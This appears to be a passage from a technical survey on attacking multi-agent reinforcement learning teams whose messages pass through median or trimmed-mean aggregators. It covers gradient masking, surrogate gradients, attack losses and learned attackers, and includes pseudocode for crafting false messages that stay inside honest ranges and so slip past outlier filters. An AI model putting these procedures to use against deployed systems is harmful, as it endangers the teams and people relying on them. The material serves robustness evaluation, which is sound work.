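*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identified this mistake in research on image classifiers. It uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design leaves an attacker without a useful gradient, even though harmful inputs still exist. Seven of nine defences from one major conference relied on this effect, and new attacks defeated six completely and one partially. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) applies the same diagnosis to networks with heavily rounded numbers, where the derivative of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere.

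Testing with an adaptive attack does not rule out the mistake. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen defences, nearly all of which had already been tested with attacks meant to be adaptive. One of these defences resembles trimming because it keeps the $k$ largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Its designers reported 50% accuracy under attack for their best version. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations of each input. Averaging would help against a median only if the perturbations were wide enough to move a false value into the range of the honest ones. If the false value starts at 10, noise of size 0.1 still gives a gradient of zero.

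A network that uses a median can also look much more robust than it is when tested with a weak attack. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020) compares nine ways of pooling the features of up to about a thousand points into one vector. The network with median pooling kept 77.6% accuracy under a one-step gradient attack, the highest of the nine, but only 14.5% under a 200-step attack with momentum, the lowest. The training procedure had the same problem, because it used seven-step PGD to produce hard examples, and seven steps were too few to find the worst ones through a median.

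In that experiment the attacker could move every point slightly, so they could always influence the median. The same was true in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), which describes a successful attack on images through a median filter. Larger filters did not force the attacker to make larger changes. An attacker who controls two of seven senders is in a worse position, because the median may come from an honest sender in every entry.

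### Starting among the honest values

The simplest remedy is a better starting point. If all compromised senders send the same $v$ and the number of senders is odd, the median is just $v$ clipped to the interval between its two reachable ends:

$$\mathrm{med}=\min\big(\max(v,\ell),u\big).$$

Inside the interval, the derivative with respect to $v$ is 1. The median of the honest messages alone always lies within the interval, so an attacker who has seen those messages can start there, with a small random offset to avoid ties. An attacker who has not seen them can start from the message a compromised sender would have sent honestly, but any entries that fall outside the interval will not move at first.

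Random restarts are easy to add, and Tramèr and colleagues note that repeating an attack often reduces a classifier's accuracy by a further 10% or more. But restarts work poorly when the starting points are far from the honest messages. A distant start puts each entry of the median at one end of its interval and keeps it there, so each restart amounts to guessing a corner of the box formed by these intervals. For an eight-number message, the box has 256 corners, and 256 restarts have about a 63% chance of finding a particular one if all are equally likely. For 64 numbers, there are far too many corners to search this way, although the attacker may need to get only the few entries that matter most to the policy right.

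### A substitute on the backward pass

A neural network computes its output in a forward pass and its gradients in a backward pass. In backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), from Athalye and colleagues, the attacker runs the true defence forward and replaces its derivative with that of a similar smooth function on the way back. For a median, an obvious substitute is the mean. The attacker computes the real median $z$, takes the policy's gradient at $z$, and gives every sender a share of $1/n$:

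$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial m_j}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial z}.$$

This is easy to implement with *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019), a software toolbox for such attacks. It provides a wrapper that leaves any component's forward pass unchanged and replaces its backward pass.

In the two-number example, the substitute gradient is positive in both entries, so each PGD step lowers both entries of the two false messages by 0.5, starting from $(10,10)$. The margin stays at 2.3 for the first eight steps because the false values are still no lower than the honest values that set the median. The margin then begins to fall, and the receiver stops at step 19, so an attack limited to ten steps would have failed.

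The approximate gradient can also push a false value too far. Once the value has passed the end of the interval, moving it further doesn't change the aggregate, but the gradient keeps pushing it out. If the policy later requires the aggregate to move back, the false value must first return to the interval before it has any effect. Keeping false values within the range of the honest ones limits how far they have to return.

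A cruder version replaces the median with the mean on both passes, finds harmful messages for that modified team, and sends them to the real one. This transfer attack can fail because the same messages may produce a different aggregate in the real team. Suppose a receiver makes a mistake only when the second number of the aggregate is between 0.85 and 0.95. To make the mean 0.9, both compromised senders have to send 0.6, since $(5.1+1.2)/7=0.9$. The real median is then 0.6 and the attack fails, although sending 0.9 would have worked. Athalye and colleagues likewise found that, against two defences, making the replacement on both passes was either useless or many times less effective than making it only on the backward pass.

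Transfer from a mean has nevertheless produced the most relevant measurement so far. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposes an image classifier that combines predictions from several of its layers with a rule called CrossMax, which rescales the scores and then takes the third-highest score for each class. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the rule masks gradients, although the original paper had concluded that it very likely does not. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy was 88.9% on clean images, 61.8% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and 54.0% under PGD with 500 steps. Perturbations computed against a version that used a mean reduced the real classifier's accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging over the classifier's random noise, using more steps and changing the loss reduced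 it to 11.3%.

The test used only 100 images, but the drop is much too large to be due to chance. The test also involved one classifier whose whole input the attacker could perturb. In a message layer, the honest senders limit how far the attacker can shift the aggregate, so fixing the gradient may not produce as large a drop.

### A soft median

Another way to get a gradient is to attack a smooth version of the rule. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, define a Soft Median as a weighted average in which inputs far from the coordinate-wise median count for less. A temperature $T$ controls how quickly the weights fall off. Applied to one entry, the rule is

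$$s=\sum_j w_jv_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{\exp(-|v_j-\mathrm{med}|/T)}{\sum_i\exp(-|v_i-\mathrm{med}|/T)}.$$

A very high temperature $T$ gives the mean, and a very low one gives the median. Geisler and colleagues use one weight per message instead of one per entry, so at low temperatures their rule returns the received message nearest to the coordinate-wise median. To approximate the coordinate-wise rule, an attacker needs separate weights for each entry.

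With a soft rule every false value has some influence, but the gradient can point the wrong way. For a false value $v_j$ above the median, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial v_j}=w_j\Big(1-\frac{v_j-s}{T}\Big),$$

which is negative when $v_j$ exceeds $s$ by more than $T$. Lowering such a value increases its weight so much that the average goes up. In the example, with both false values of $y$ at 10 and $T=1$, the soft median is about 1.33 and the derivative is about −0.0006. An attacker trying to lower the aggregate would move the false values even higher.

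With $T=20$ the derivative is positive, so the attacker should start with a temperature larger than the distance the false values have to move and lower it gradually as they get closer. This takes more steps and some tuning. The attacker also has to test the result on the real median, because a message that works at a moderate temperature may fail there. Even a smooth function may not have a useful gradient. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong gradient masking in fully differentiable image models.

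### Finding the aggregate first

The attacker can avoid the zero gradients by running PGD over the box of reachable aggregates, which needs only the policy's gradient, and then constructing messages that produce the chosen aggregate. Athalye and colleagues use the same idea, which they call reparameterization, against defences that preprocess the input, by searching directly over inputs that the preprocessing leaves unchanged.

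The procedure below works for a median when fewer than half of the senders are compromised and for a trimmed mean when $t\ge b$. `AGG(H[e], b, v)` is the output of the true rule on entry `e` of the honest messages together with `b` copies of `v`.

```
input: honest messages H, number of compromised senders b,
       receiver policy and its current observation,
       action a0 that the receiver takes without an attack

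for each entry e:
    low[e]  = AGG(H[e], b, smallest value in H[e])
    high[e] = AGG(H[e], b, largest value in H[e])

best = none
for each restart:
    z = honest aggregate on the first restart,
        otherwise a random point between low and high
    repeat S times:
        margin = score(a0, z) - highest score of any other action at z
        if margin is the lowest so far: best = z
        z = z - step * (high - low) * sign(gradient of margin at z)
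        clip z to [low, high] in every entry
    evaluate the final z in the same way

for each entry e:
    find v[e] between the smallest and largest value in H[e]
        by bisection, so that AGG(H[e], b, v[e]) = best[e]

send v from every compromised sender
run the real aggregator and policy on the messages and record the action
```

In the two-number example with a median, a search that starts at $(2,1)$ with a step size of 0.1 reaches $(1,0.67)$ after three steps, where the margin is −0.06. Both compromised senders send $(1,0.67)$, and the receiver stops. With a trimmed mean, the message usually differs from the aggregate. For example, both senders send 0.3 to make the aggregate's second entry 0.6, as in the table above. In both cases, each false value stays within the honest range for its entry, so a filter that looks for extreme values will not catch it.

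Each step costs one forward and one backward pass through the receiver policy, and the bisection is cheap. Several things can still go wrong:

- If the attacker has only an estimate of the honest messages, the box and the bisection are both slightly off, and the attack may miss a target near the edge of the harmful region.
- A cap on how far each false message may move from the original shrinks the reachable set. With a separate cap for each entry the set is still a box, but a cap on Euclidean distance links the entries and the simple clipping no longer works.
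- If messages can contain only certain values, such as whole numbers, the attacker has to round the result, which can undo the attack.
- PGD can get stuck inside the box because of the policy itself. A failed search does not prove that the box is safe.

The last line of the procedure helps catch ordinary bugs. An earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times too large. They recommend saving the final inputs to disk and testing them on the original defence with a separate script.

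### Several senders and several receivers

Optimizing two compromised senders separately can stall even from a good starting point. Suppose their second numbers are 1.2 and 1.3. The median is 1.2, so only the first sender gets a gradient, and PGD lowers that sender's value. Once the value drops below 1, the median becomes the honest value 1 and neither sender gets a gradient. The attack ends there, although the two senders could have lowered the median to 0.5 together.

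Having the compromised senders all send the same message solves this and leaves the attacker only one vector to optimize. *Fall of Empires* (2019) uses identical vectors from 12 of 25 senders to break a median in distributed training. But identical messages are easy to spot. For a median, only one compromised sender has to send the target value, as long as the others are on the correct sides of it. If the target is 0.9, one sender can send 0.9 and the other can send anything lower.

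With several receivers, the attacker can repeat the procedure for each of them if the channel allows a different message on every link. With a broadcast message, each receiver $i$ may hear a different set of honest messages, so it has its own interval $[\ell_i,u_i]$ in each entry. For a median and a shared message $v$, the attacker minimizes

$$\sum_i g_i(z_i),\qquad z_i=\min\big(\max(v,\ell_i),u_i\big).$$

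The attacker now has to optimize $v$ itself, because the aggregates are no longer independent. Suppose one receiver's interval is 0.5 to 1.6 and it errs when its aggregate is below 0.65, while another's interval is 1.2 to 2 and it errs when its aggregate is above 1.8. No single value of $v$ makes both err. A receiver also contributes no gradient in entries where $v$ is outside its interval, so the substitute backward pass is useful again.

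An attacker who optimizes a plain sum of margins can waste effort on receivers that have already changed their action. Geisler and colleagues had this problem when attacking many graph nodes at once and replaced the usual loss with the hyperbolic tangent of the margin, which flattens out for nodes that are already clearly misclassified.

### Signs that an attack has failed

Athalye and colleagues list several symptoms of obfuscated gradients, and *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turns some common attack failures into automatic checks. Most of these symptoms and checks also apply to a message layer with small changes.

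- **The false messages have zero gradient.** Measure this for the compromised senders only. The gradient over all messages looks healthy because the honest senders receive it. Zero can also mean that the attack has finished, with the false values already past the harmful end of the interval. Sending extreme values on the other side shows which is the case.
- **Random search does more harm than PGD.** A few thousand random points from the box are a quick test. If some of them change the action and PGD does not, the optimizer is at fault.
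- **A weaker attacker does better.** One-step attacks should not beat iterative ones, and attacks without access to the gradient should not beat those with it. *Fluently Lying* (2026) treats transfer attacks that outperform white-box attacks as the main signature of the problem.
- **More steps or a larger budget does not help.** *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses both checks. Against a median, harm should level off once false values can pass the honest ones, but it should not decrease. If it does, the likely reason is that a larger budget lets PGD start further out, where it stalls.
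- **The attack discards its own successes.** Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four popular software libraries returned the last input it tried, even when an earlier one had worked.
- **The loss is still falling at the end.** Pintor and colleagues flag a run if its best loss improved by at least 1% of its total range over the last ten steps.

Athalye and colleagues expect an attack with no limit on the size of the change to succeed every time. That test does not apply to a median, because a minority of senders cannot move it outside its interval however large their values are. A test with a known answer is more useful. Zhang and colleagues ran one on the original CrossMax evaluation by retraining the classifier's last layer so that a harmful input existed near every image. The original attack found it only 60% of the time. For a message layer, a tester could temporarily replace the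 receiver policy with a linear one, for which the formula in the previous section gives exactly the steps at which an attack can succeed. Missing any of those steps would show a fault in the attack.

Evaluators should also run several attacks and keep the worst result for each case. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) does this for a classifier with a discontinuous step, combining AutoAttack with attacks through several smooth stand-ins for the step. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) shows that an adaptive attack can be weaker than a standard one. It tests image classifiers that adjust to each incoming batch, so a few malicious images can change the prediction for another image. White-box PGD succeeded 72.36% of the time when the classifier used batch means and 18.36% when it used medians. The adaptive attack added a penalty to keep the median of the malicious values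 close to that of the honest ones, and it succeeded against the median version only 7.47% of the time.

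## What should the attacker optimize if the aim is to harm the team?

The search in the previous section looks for any aggregate that changes the receiver's action, but a changed action may do the team little harm. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give an example from the video game Pong. When the ball is close to the agent's paddle, a small change to the image makes the agent move down instead of up and miss the ball. The same kind of attack has no effect on the score when the ball is far away.

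Teams show the same pattern. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, altered the observations of one agent in a StarCraft team. A one-step attack that only steered the agent away from its preferred action left the team with a score of 28.7%, compared with 3.4% when the agent acted at random. An iterative attack aimed at the action the agent valued least reduced the team's win rate from 98.9% to 7.33%. The likely reason, according to *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is that when an attack only suppresses the best action, agents choose their next-best one, which sometimes still works.

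### Three losses

Standen and colleagues compare three losses for attacks on messages. Their agents learn by Q-learning, so the receiver policy outputs a value $Q(a)$ for every action $a$, an estimate of the total future reward after taking it. The receiver takes the action with the highest value. Call that action $a_0$ and the one with the lowest value $a_w$, both before the attack, and let $D(a)=Q(a_0)-Q(a)$ be the value gap of action $a$. A softmax turns the values into probabilities, $p(a)=e^{Q(a)}/\sum_b e^{Q(b)}$. The attacker then changes the messages to make one of these losses as large as possible:

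$$L_{\text{untargeted}}=-\log p(a_0),\qquad L_{\text{maximum}}=\log p(a_w),\qquad L_{\text{weighted}}=\frac{\sum_a D(a)\log p(a)}{\sum_a D(a)}.$$

The untargeted loss makes the original action less probable and is indifferent to what replaces it. The maximum loss makes the worst action more probable. The weighted loss favours every alternative in proportion to its value gap, to balance the harm of an action against the difficulty of causing it. (The paper's printed formula for the maximum loss has the largest value gap in the numerator of the softmax. The version above follows its verbal description.)

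Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues had already proposed aiming for the worst action in attacks on single agents, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They pointed out that lowering the probability of the best action does not necessarily raise that of the worst.

Suppose a receiver values actions A, B and C at 2, 1.8 and 0, which a softmax converts to probabilities of 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07. The team loses 0.2 if the receiver switches from A to B, and 2 if it switches to C. The derivatives of the untargeted loss with respect to the three values are −0.49, 0.42 and 0.07, so an attacker who follows this gradient pushes B's value up six times as strongly as C's, even though switching to B does less harm.

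Suppose the attacker can reach three other aggregates, where the policy outputs the values below. The weighted loss uses the original gaps, which give B a weight of 0.09 and C a weight of 0.91.

| Aggregate | Values of A, B, C | Action | Cost to the team | Untargeted | Maximum | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest | 2, 1.8, 0 | A | 0 | 0.67 | −2.67 | −2.51 |
| first | 1, 2.6, −0.5 | B | 0.2 | **1.82** | −3.32 | −3.04 |
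| second | 1.5, −1, 1.3 | A | 0 | 0.64 | **−0.84** | −1.05 |
| third | 1.2, 1.1, 1.3 | C | 2 | 1.10 | −1.00 | **−1.02** |

The untargeted loss selects the first aggregate, which changes the action but does almost no harm. The maximum loss selects the second, which gives C its highest probability, but the agent still chooses A. The weighted loss selects the third and does the most harm, though only by a small margin. With other numbers, it could also select a harmless aggregate.

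An attacker can make the final choice without relying on a loss. Pattanaik and colleagues try several perturbations, check which action each one causes, and keep the one whose action has the lowest value in the true state. In the table, this rule selects the third aggregate. If there are few actions, the attacker can also go through the other actions from worst to best, search for an aggregate that causes each one, and stop at the first success.

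### Choosing the messages, the receiver and the moment

Standen and colleagues alter messages to only one receiver per time step and use gradients to decide which one. For receiver $i$ and sender $j$, they add up the absolute derivatives of the loss with respect to the numbers in the message:

$$P_{ij}=\sum_{k}\left|\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial m_{ij}[k]}\right|.$$

For each receiver, the attacker keeps the messages with the largest $P_{ij}$ and adds up their scores. It then picks the receiver with the highest total as the victim and attacks only if that total exceeds a threshold.

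The attacker computes each perturbation by PGD with 20 steps of size 0.1 and a distance cap of 1. There are five environments:

- a navigation game in which three agents move to a landmark;
- two versions of Predator-Prey, one restricted to a grid and one that also allows diagonal moves;
- two versions of Traffic Junction, a small one with one crossing and up to five cars, and a large one with four crossings and up to 20 cars.

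The agents either share their observations or use Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL), in which they learn what to send from a fixed set of messages. Testing attacks at about a quarter, half and three quarters of the time steps brings the total to 30 scenarios. The baseline attacks use the untargeted loss, alter randomly chosen messages, and use simple statistics of the receiver's values to choose which agent to attack and when. One baseline, from Lin, Hong and colleagues' work on video games, attacks when the gap between the best and worst actions is largest. In that work, well-timed attacks on a quarter of the steps reduced the reward as much as attacking at every step.

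Standen and colleagues' own attacks had the greatest impact in half of the scenarios, where they improved on the baselines by 42% on average. Choosing messages by gradient did at least as well as choosing them at random in 29 of the 30 scenarios. The table shows the team's reward with shared observations when the attacks cover about half of the steps. The three middle columns show the attacks that use gradients to select messages, receivers and moments to attack.

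| Environment | No attack | Untargeted | Maximum | Weighted | Untargeted, timed by value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.39 | 1.46 | 1.52 |
| Predator-Prey, grid | 42.4 | 34.2 | 34.6 | 35.7 | 37.8 |
| Predator-Prey, diagonal | 35.6 | 30.6 | 24.0 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| Traffic Junction, small | −1.33 | −7.48 | −9.82 | −8.77 | −8.03 |
| Traffic Junction, large | −28.2 | −31.7 | −218.4 | −210.6 | −188.7 |

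The two losses differ most in large Traffic Junction, where the untargeted loss left the reward near −31 at all three attack rates, while the weighted loss reduced it to between −164 and −220. The first section described a nearly harmless attack that changed the victim's action every time. That attack was an untargeted baseline that chose victims by the ratio of their highest to their lowest value, and it did hardly any more damage at higher attack rates.

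### How much of the difference comes from timing

It is tempting to credit the loss for this contrast, but cars in Traffic Junction have only two actions, stop and go. With two actions, there is only one alternative to the original action, so the maximum and weighted losses are identical. Let $g$ be the gap between the two values and $p$ the probability of the original action. The gradients with respect to the messages are

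$$\nabla L_{\text{untargeted}}=-(1-p)\,\nabla g,\qquad \nabla L_{\text{maximum}}=\nabla L_{\text{weighted}}=-p\,\nabla g.$$

All three losses push the messages in the same direction, so PGD with steps of fixed length produces the same false messages from the same starting point, whichever loss it uses.

The gradients differ in size, which the attack uses to choose its victim. The gradient of the maximum loss is larger by a factor of $p/(1-p)=e^{g}$. The penalty for a collision is 10 points, so for a car that must stop to avoid one, $g$ could be around 10 and the factor around 22,000. An attacker who ranks cars by the untargeted gradient will almost never select that car. The attacker will tend to select a car for which stopping and going are about equally good, so changing its action does no harm.

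The baseline timed by value gap supports this explanation. It also uses the untargeted loss, but it picks the car and moment with the most at stake. When it attacked three quarters of the steps, it reduced the reward to −261.1, the largest drop in the study. In the small version, which has at most five cars to choose from, the untargeted attack with gradient selection did more damage relative to the others, as expected if its weakness is how it chooses victims.

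Diagonal Predator-Prey has more actions, so the losses can produce different false messages there. The weighted loss did best, but the untargeted baseline timed by value gap came close. In the grid version, the untargeted loss did slightly better than the other two. The ablation appears to change the loss for both selection and perturbation, so it cannot separate the two effects. A fair comparison would use each loss to attack the same receivers at the same moments.

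When choosing when to attack, the attacker has to weigh how easily the receiver can be misled against how much harm the mistake would do. Zheng and Chen's attack on federated training, described earlier, succeeded by picking states where the policy was almost undecided. In a deployed team, an undecided receiver is easy to mislead, but the mistake may do no harm. When the choice of action matters a lot, the receiver usually has a strong preference and is harder to mislead. In small Traffic Junction at the lowest attack rate, the baseline that timed its attacks by value gap changed the action at only 23% of attacked steps, yet it did more damage than a baseline that changed it at every attacked step.

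### Weak results against RIAL

The attacks were much less effective against RIAL. In both traffic environments, the attacks with gradient selection changed the receiver's action at no more than 6% of the attacked steps. The largest drop in Predator-Prey, from 35.5 to 29.7, occurred in the diagonal version under the maximum loss, where the predators still caught about as many prey as before, but later. Navigation was more vulnerable. The same attack reduced the reward there from 0.68 to 0.11 when it covered three quarters of the steps.

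The limit on the perturbation may account for part of this. A RIAL message in these experiments has two numbers, each 1 or −1, so neighbouring messages are 2 apart. A perturbation of length 1 reaches at most halfway to the nearest alternative. An attacker who could replace the whole message would have more influence. Standen and colleagues suggest defending such channels by rounding every incoming message to the nearest valid one. This removes small perturbations and forces the attacker to replace messages outright.

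Some attacks helped the team. With shared observations in the navigation game, several attacks made at a quarter of the steps raised the reward from 1.56 to about 2. With RIAL, one attack raised it from 0.68 to 1.38. Standen and colleagues attribute this to training having stopped at local optima, policies that were good but not the best, so a forced change of action sometimes led to a better outcome. They conclude that their agents were less well trained than assumed in the attack's design.

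### When the value estimates are wrong

These failures matter for any attacker who uses the receiver's own values to decide what is harmful. If the values are wrong, the action with the lowest value may be a good one. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues point out that values in teams also become unreliable once one agent misbehaves, because the networks that estimate a team's total reward are trained on the assumption that every agent will choose its best action. Their attack therefore learns by trial and error which action to cause. They also found that the perturbation often failed when the value gap was too large, so they added a penalty for such targets.

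Another option is to use a critic, a network that estimates the value of all the agents' actions together and that many algorithms train alongside the policies. Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *SAJA*, perturb both observations and actions in Predator-Prey and warn that an imperfect critic gives poor gradients. They combine its value with the distance between the new action $a'$ and the original action $a$:

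$$L=-\alpha\,Q(s,a')+\beta\,\lVert a'-a\rVert_2 .$$

If the critic's gradient is poor, the second term still pushes the agent away from its normal behaviour. Guo and colleagues report that the combination did better than either term alone.

An attack that greatly changes the agents' actions may still do little harm. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests attacks on sensor readings in a robotic-hand task with six agents, three of them compromised. Against one training algorithm, an attack that maximized the change in action caused no safety violations, while an attack that used a critic to choose harmful actions raised the safety cost from 0 to 18.6. The team's reward did not fall under the second attack, so an operator who monitored only the reward would have missed it.

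Teammates can also compensate for a mistake. The attack proposed in that paper chooses the compromised agents' actions $a_M$ on the assumption that the others will respond as well as they can within a small range:

$$\max_{a_M}\;\min_{v}\;Q_c(s,a_M,a_U+v).$$

Here $Q_c$ is the critic's estimate of safety cost, $a_U$ is the other agents' normal actions, and $v$ is their response. This raised the cost further to 21.4, but the improvement is uncertain because both figures varied by more than 9 between episodes or runs.

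The attacker also has to consider how several changed actions interact. Suppose one car is about to enter a crossing while another waits for it. Making the waiting car go causes a collision. If the attacker also makes the first car stop, there is no collision, even though each car is now taking its own lowest-valued action. For a message broadcast to many receivers, adding up their separate value gaps can therefore give a misleading estimate of the harm to the team.

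These objectives all judge an attack by its effect at one moment. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes gradient attacks for ignoring long-term consequences. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses when to start an attack based on the predicted loss of value over several steps. The next section covers attackers that look further ahead because they are trained over whole episodes.

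### What changes when the messages pass through a median

None of these experiments included a median or a trimmed mean. Standen and colleagues tested only undefended agents, so we cannot tell from the damage they measured how much harm an attacker could do through a robust aggregator.

The case for aiming at costly actions should carry over, because it depends on what the actions do in the environment and not on how the messages are combined. The attacker can compute all three losses at any aggregate in the reachable box. Let $Q^\circ$ be the receiver's values at the honest aggregate and $a(z)$ the action it takes at aggregate $z$. The largest loss of value that the attacker can cause at this step is

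$$H=\max_{z\in B}\big[Q^\circ(a_0)-Q^\circ(a(z))\big].$$

$H$ accounts for both how much harm an action would do and whether the attacker can induce it. In the example with three actions, $H$ is 2 if the attacker can reach the third aggregate, but only 0.2 if the median prevents this. Ranking receivers and moments by $H$ would avoid the mistake of the untargeted attack in traffic, if the receiver's values are accurate. Only an experiment can show whether a minority of senders can usually induce the harmful actions.

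Ranking messages by gradient is unlikely to work in the same form, because most senders have no gradient through a median. Suppose an attacker can compromise any two senders of the five distance reports from the first section (2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 metres) and wants to raise the median. Only the sender of 2.2 has a nonzero gradient, so the other four are tied in the ranking for second place. But adding the sender of 2.0 lets the attacker raise the median to 2.4, while adding the sender of 2.4 raises it only to 2.3. The attacker can instead compute the box for every possible set of senders, which means checking 56 sets if three of eight senders are compromised.

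RIAL's apparent robustness may not hold under a different threat model either. With an odd number of messages whose entries are 1 or −1, the coordinate-wise median is a majority vote on each entry. If two of seven senders are compromised and can replace their messages, they can flip any entry on which the five honest senders split three to two, but not one on which they split four to one. The attack's success then depends on how often the honest senders are this closely divided, and the limit of 1 on the perturbation no longer applies.

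Adding a median could also change what the team learns. In Traffic Junction, sometimes only one car can see an approaching vehicle, and a median would discard its warning even without an attack. A team trained with a median would have to learn to act without such warnings, so its actions and values could differ considerably from those of the teams that Standen and colleagues attacked. Testing the attack losses against a median would therefore require training a new team with the median first, then comparing the losses on that team.

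## How are attackers trained when the harm comes many steps later?

The most harmful message at one step may not be the most harmful for the whole episode. Suppose the team would earn 10 if a receiver went left, 9 if it went right and 6 if it waited, provided nobody interfered again. An attacker who relies on these values makes the receiver wait, which reduces the team's reward by 4. But the route on the right may lead to a place where the honest messages differ widely, so that a few false ones can move the median far enough to ruin the mission. If the attacker sends the receiver right, the team loses 1 at first and the other 9 a few steps later, for a total of 10. An attacker can find plans like this by reinforcement learning, the same method that trained the team.

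### The attacker's own learning problem

Once training has finished and the team's policies are fixed, an attacker can treat them as part of the environment. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) proved this for attacks on what a single agent observes, and the argument carries over to messages. Let $s$ be the full state, including the agents' histories and the honest messages $h$. The attacker picks false messages $\hat m$, the aggregator outputs $z=\mathrm{AGG}(h,\hat m)$, the receiver takes action $a$, and the environment moves to $s'$ with reward $r$. For the attacker, the transition probabilities and reward are

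$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat m)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s,z)\,p(s'\mid s,a),\qquad \hat r=-r,$$

where $p$ includes whatever the teammates do. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, a problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The false messages are its actions.

With a median or a sufficiently trimmed mean and a single receiver, the attacker can choose the aggregate directly from the reachable box $B(s)$. The largest total loss it can cause from state $s$ onwards then satisfies

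$$W(s)=\max_{z\in B(s)}\mathbb E\big[-r+\gamma W(s')\mid s,z\big],$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The one-step measure $H$ from the previous section uses the receiver's own values, which assume honest messages from the next step on. $W$ assumes that the attack continues. Solving this equation gives the true worst case for the given compromised senders.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) solve such a problem on a small grid in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. The agent earns 1 at its target and loses 1 at each trap, and the attacker can shift its perceived position by one cell. Without an attack, the agent reaches the target. Under the optimal attack, it walks into a trap repeatedly, and its total reward falls without limit. The agent uses a table, so the attack doesn't depend on any quirk of a neural network.

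Realistic tasks have too many states to solve exactly, so the attacker trains a network instead. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing this attacker, because training may not reach the optimum. The damage it does is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, and a team that withstands it may still lose to a stronger attacker.

### Training without a derivative

The loop below adapts Zhang and colleagues' algorithm to a message layer.

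```
input: fixed team, aggregator, simulator of the task

attacker = network with random weights
for each round:
    for each episode:
        at each step:
            x = what the attacker sees
            m = false messages sampled from attacker(x)
            clip m to the allowed range
            run the real aggregator on honest and false messages
            let the receiver and its teammates act
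            store x, the sampled m, and minus the team's reward
    update the attacker so that messages followed by
        larger team losses become more likely

test the finished attacker on new episodes
```

In its simplest form, the update follows

$$\nabla_\phi J=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \hat G_t\,\nabla_\phi\log\nu_\phi(\hat m_t\mid x_t)\Big],$$

where $\nu_\phi$ is the attacker's policy with parameters $\phi$, and $\hat G_t$ is the sum of its rewards from step $t$ on. The only derivative is that of the attacker's own probabilities. The aggregator affects the rewards, but the attacker never has to differentiate it, so a median is no harder to handle than a mean in this respect. Nor does the attacker need the receiver's parameters, as long as it can run the team. A white-box attacker can make a private copy and practise on it, provided it also has a simulator of the task.

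The attacker still learns nothing in the flat regions of the median. If its false values start far outside the honest range, small random changes to them never affect the team's reward. An attacker who sees the honest messages can avoid this by having its network output a position between the two ends of each interval, then constructing messages that put the aggregate there, so that every change in the output changes the aggregate.

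### Learned attacks compared with one-step attacks

Zhang and colleagues compared learned attackers with several older attacks on four simulated walking or running robots. All the attacks made small changes to the robots' observations. The table shows average rewards for robots trained without a defence.

| Robot | No attack | Gradient of the value | Largest change of action | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker |
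|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 | 1464 | 1410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4472 | 3424 | 2869 | 1336 | 1086 |
| Ant | 5687 | 4934 | 1759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 | 5761 | 1836 | 489 | −660 |

Robust Sarsa first trains a value function meant to stay reliable under perturbation, then uses it to choose the perturbations. It often left a robot almost motionless, while the learned attacker made Ant and HalfCheetah move backwards. The comparison somewhat favours both attacks, since Zhang and colleagues reported their best results over several settings. The learned attacker still beat Robust Sarsa in all four tasks. A learned attack on messages combined by a median could have a smaller advantage, because the honest senders limit what it can do at each step.

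An attacker can also avoid derivatives by sampling several aggregates from the box and keeping the one that leads to the least valuable action. This is easy to implement and works well if harmful aggregates are common. If they fill only 1/1024 of the box, as when ten entries must each lie in a particular half of their interval, 1,000 draws have about a 62% chance of including one. The attacker considers only the current step unless it simulates the rest of the episode for each candidate. With 100 candidates per step and 60 steps per episode, attacking one episode with these simulations takes about 183,000 simulated steps.

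*Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) limited each learned attacker to 500,000 samples when comparing training methods. Once trained, an attacker needs only one pass through its network per step. But training still takes a lot of resources when every sample comes from a real system, and *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) gives this as a reason to estimate the worst case without training an attacker.

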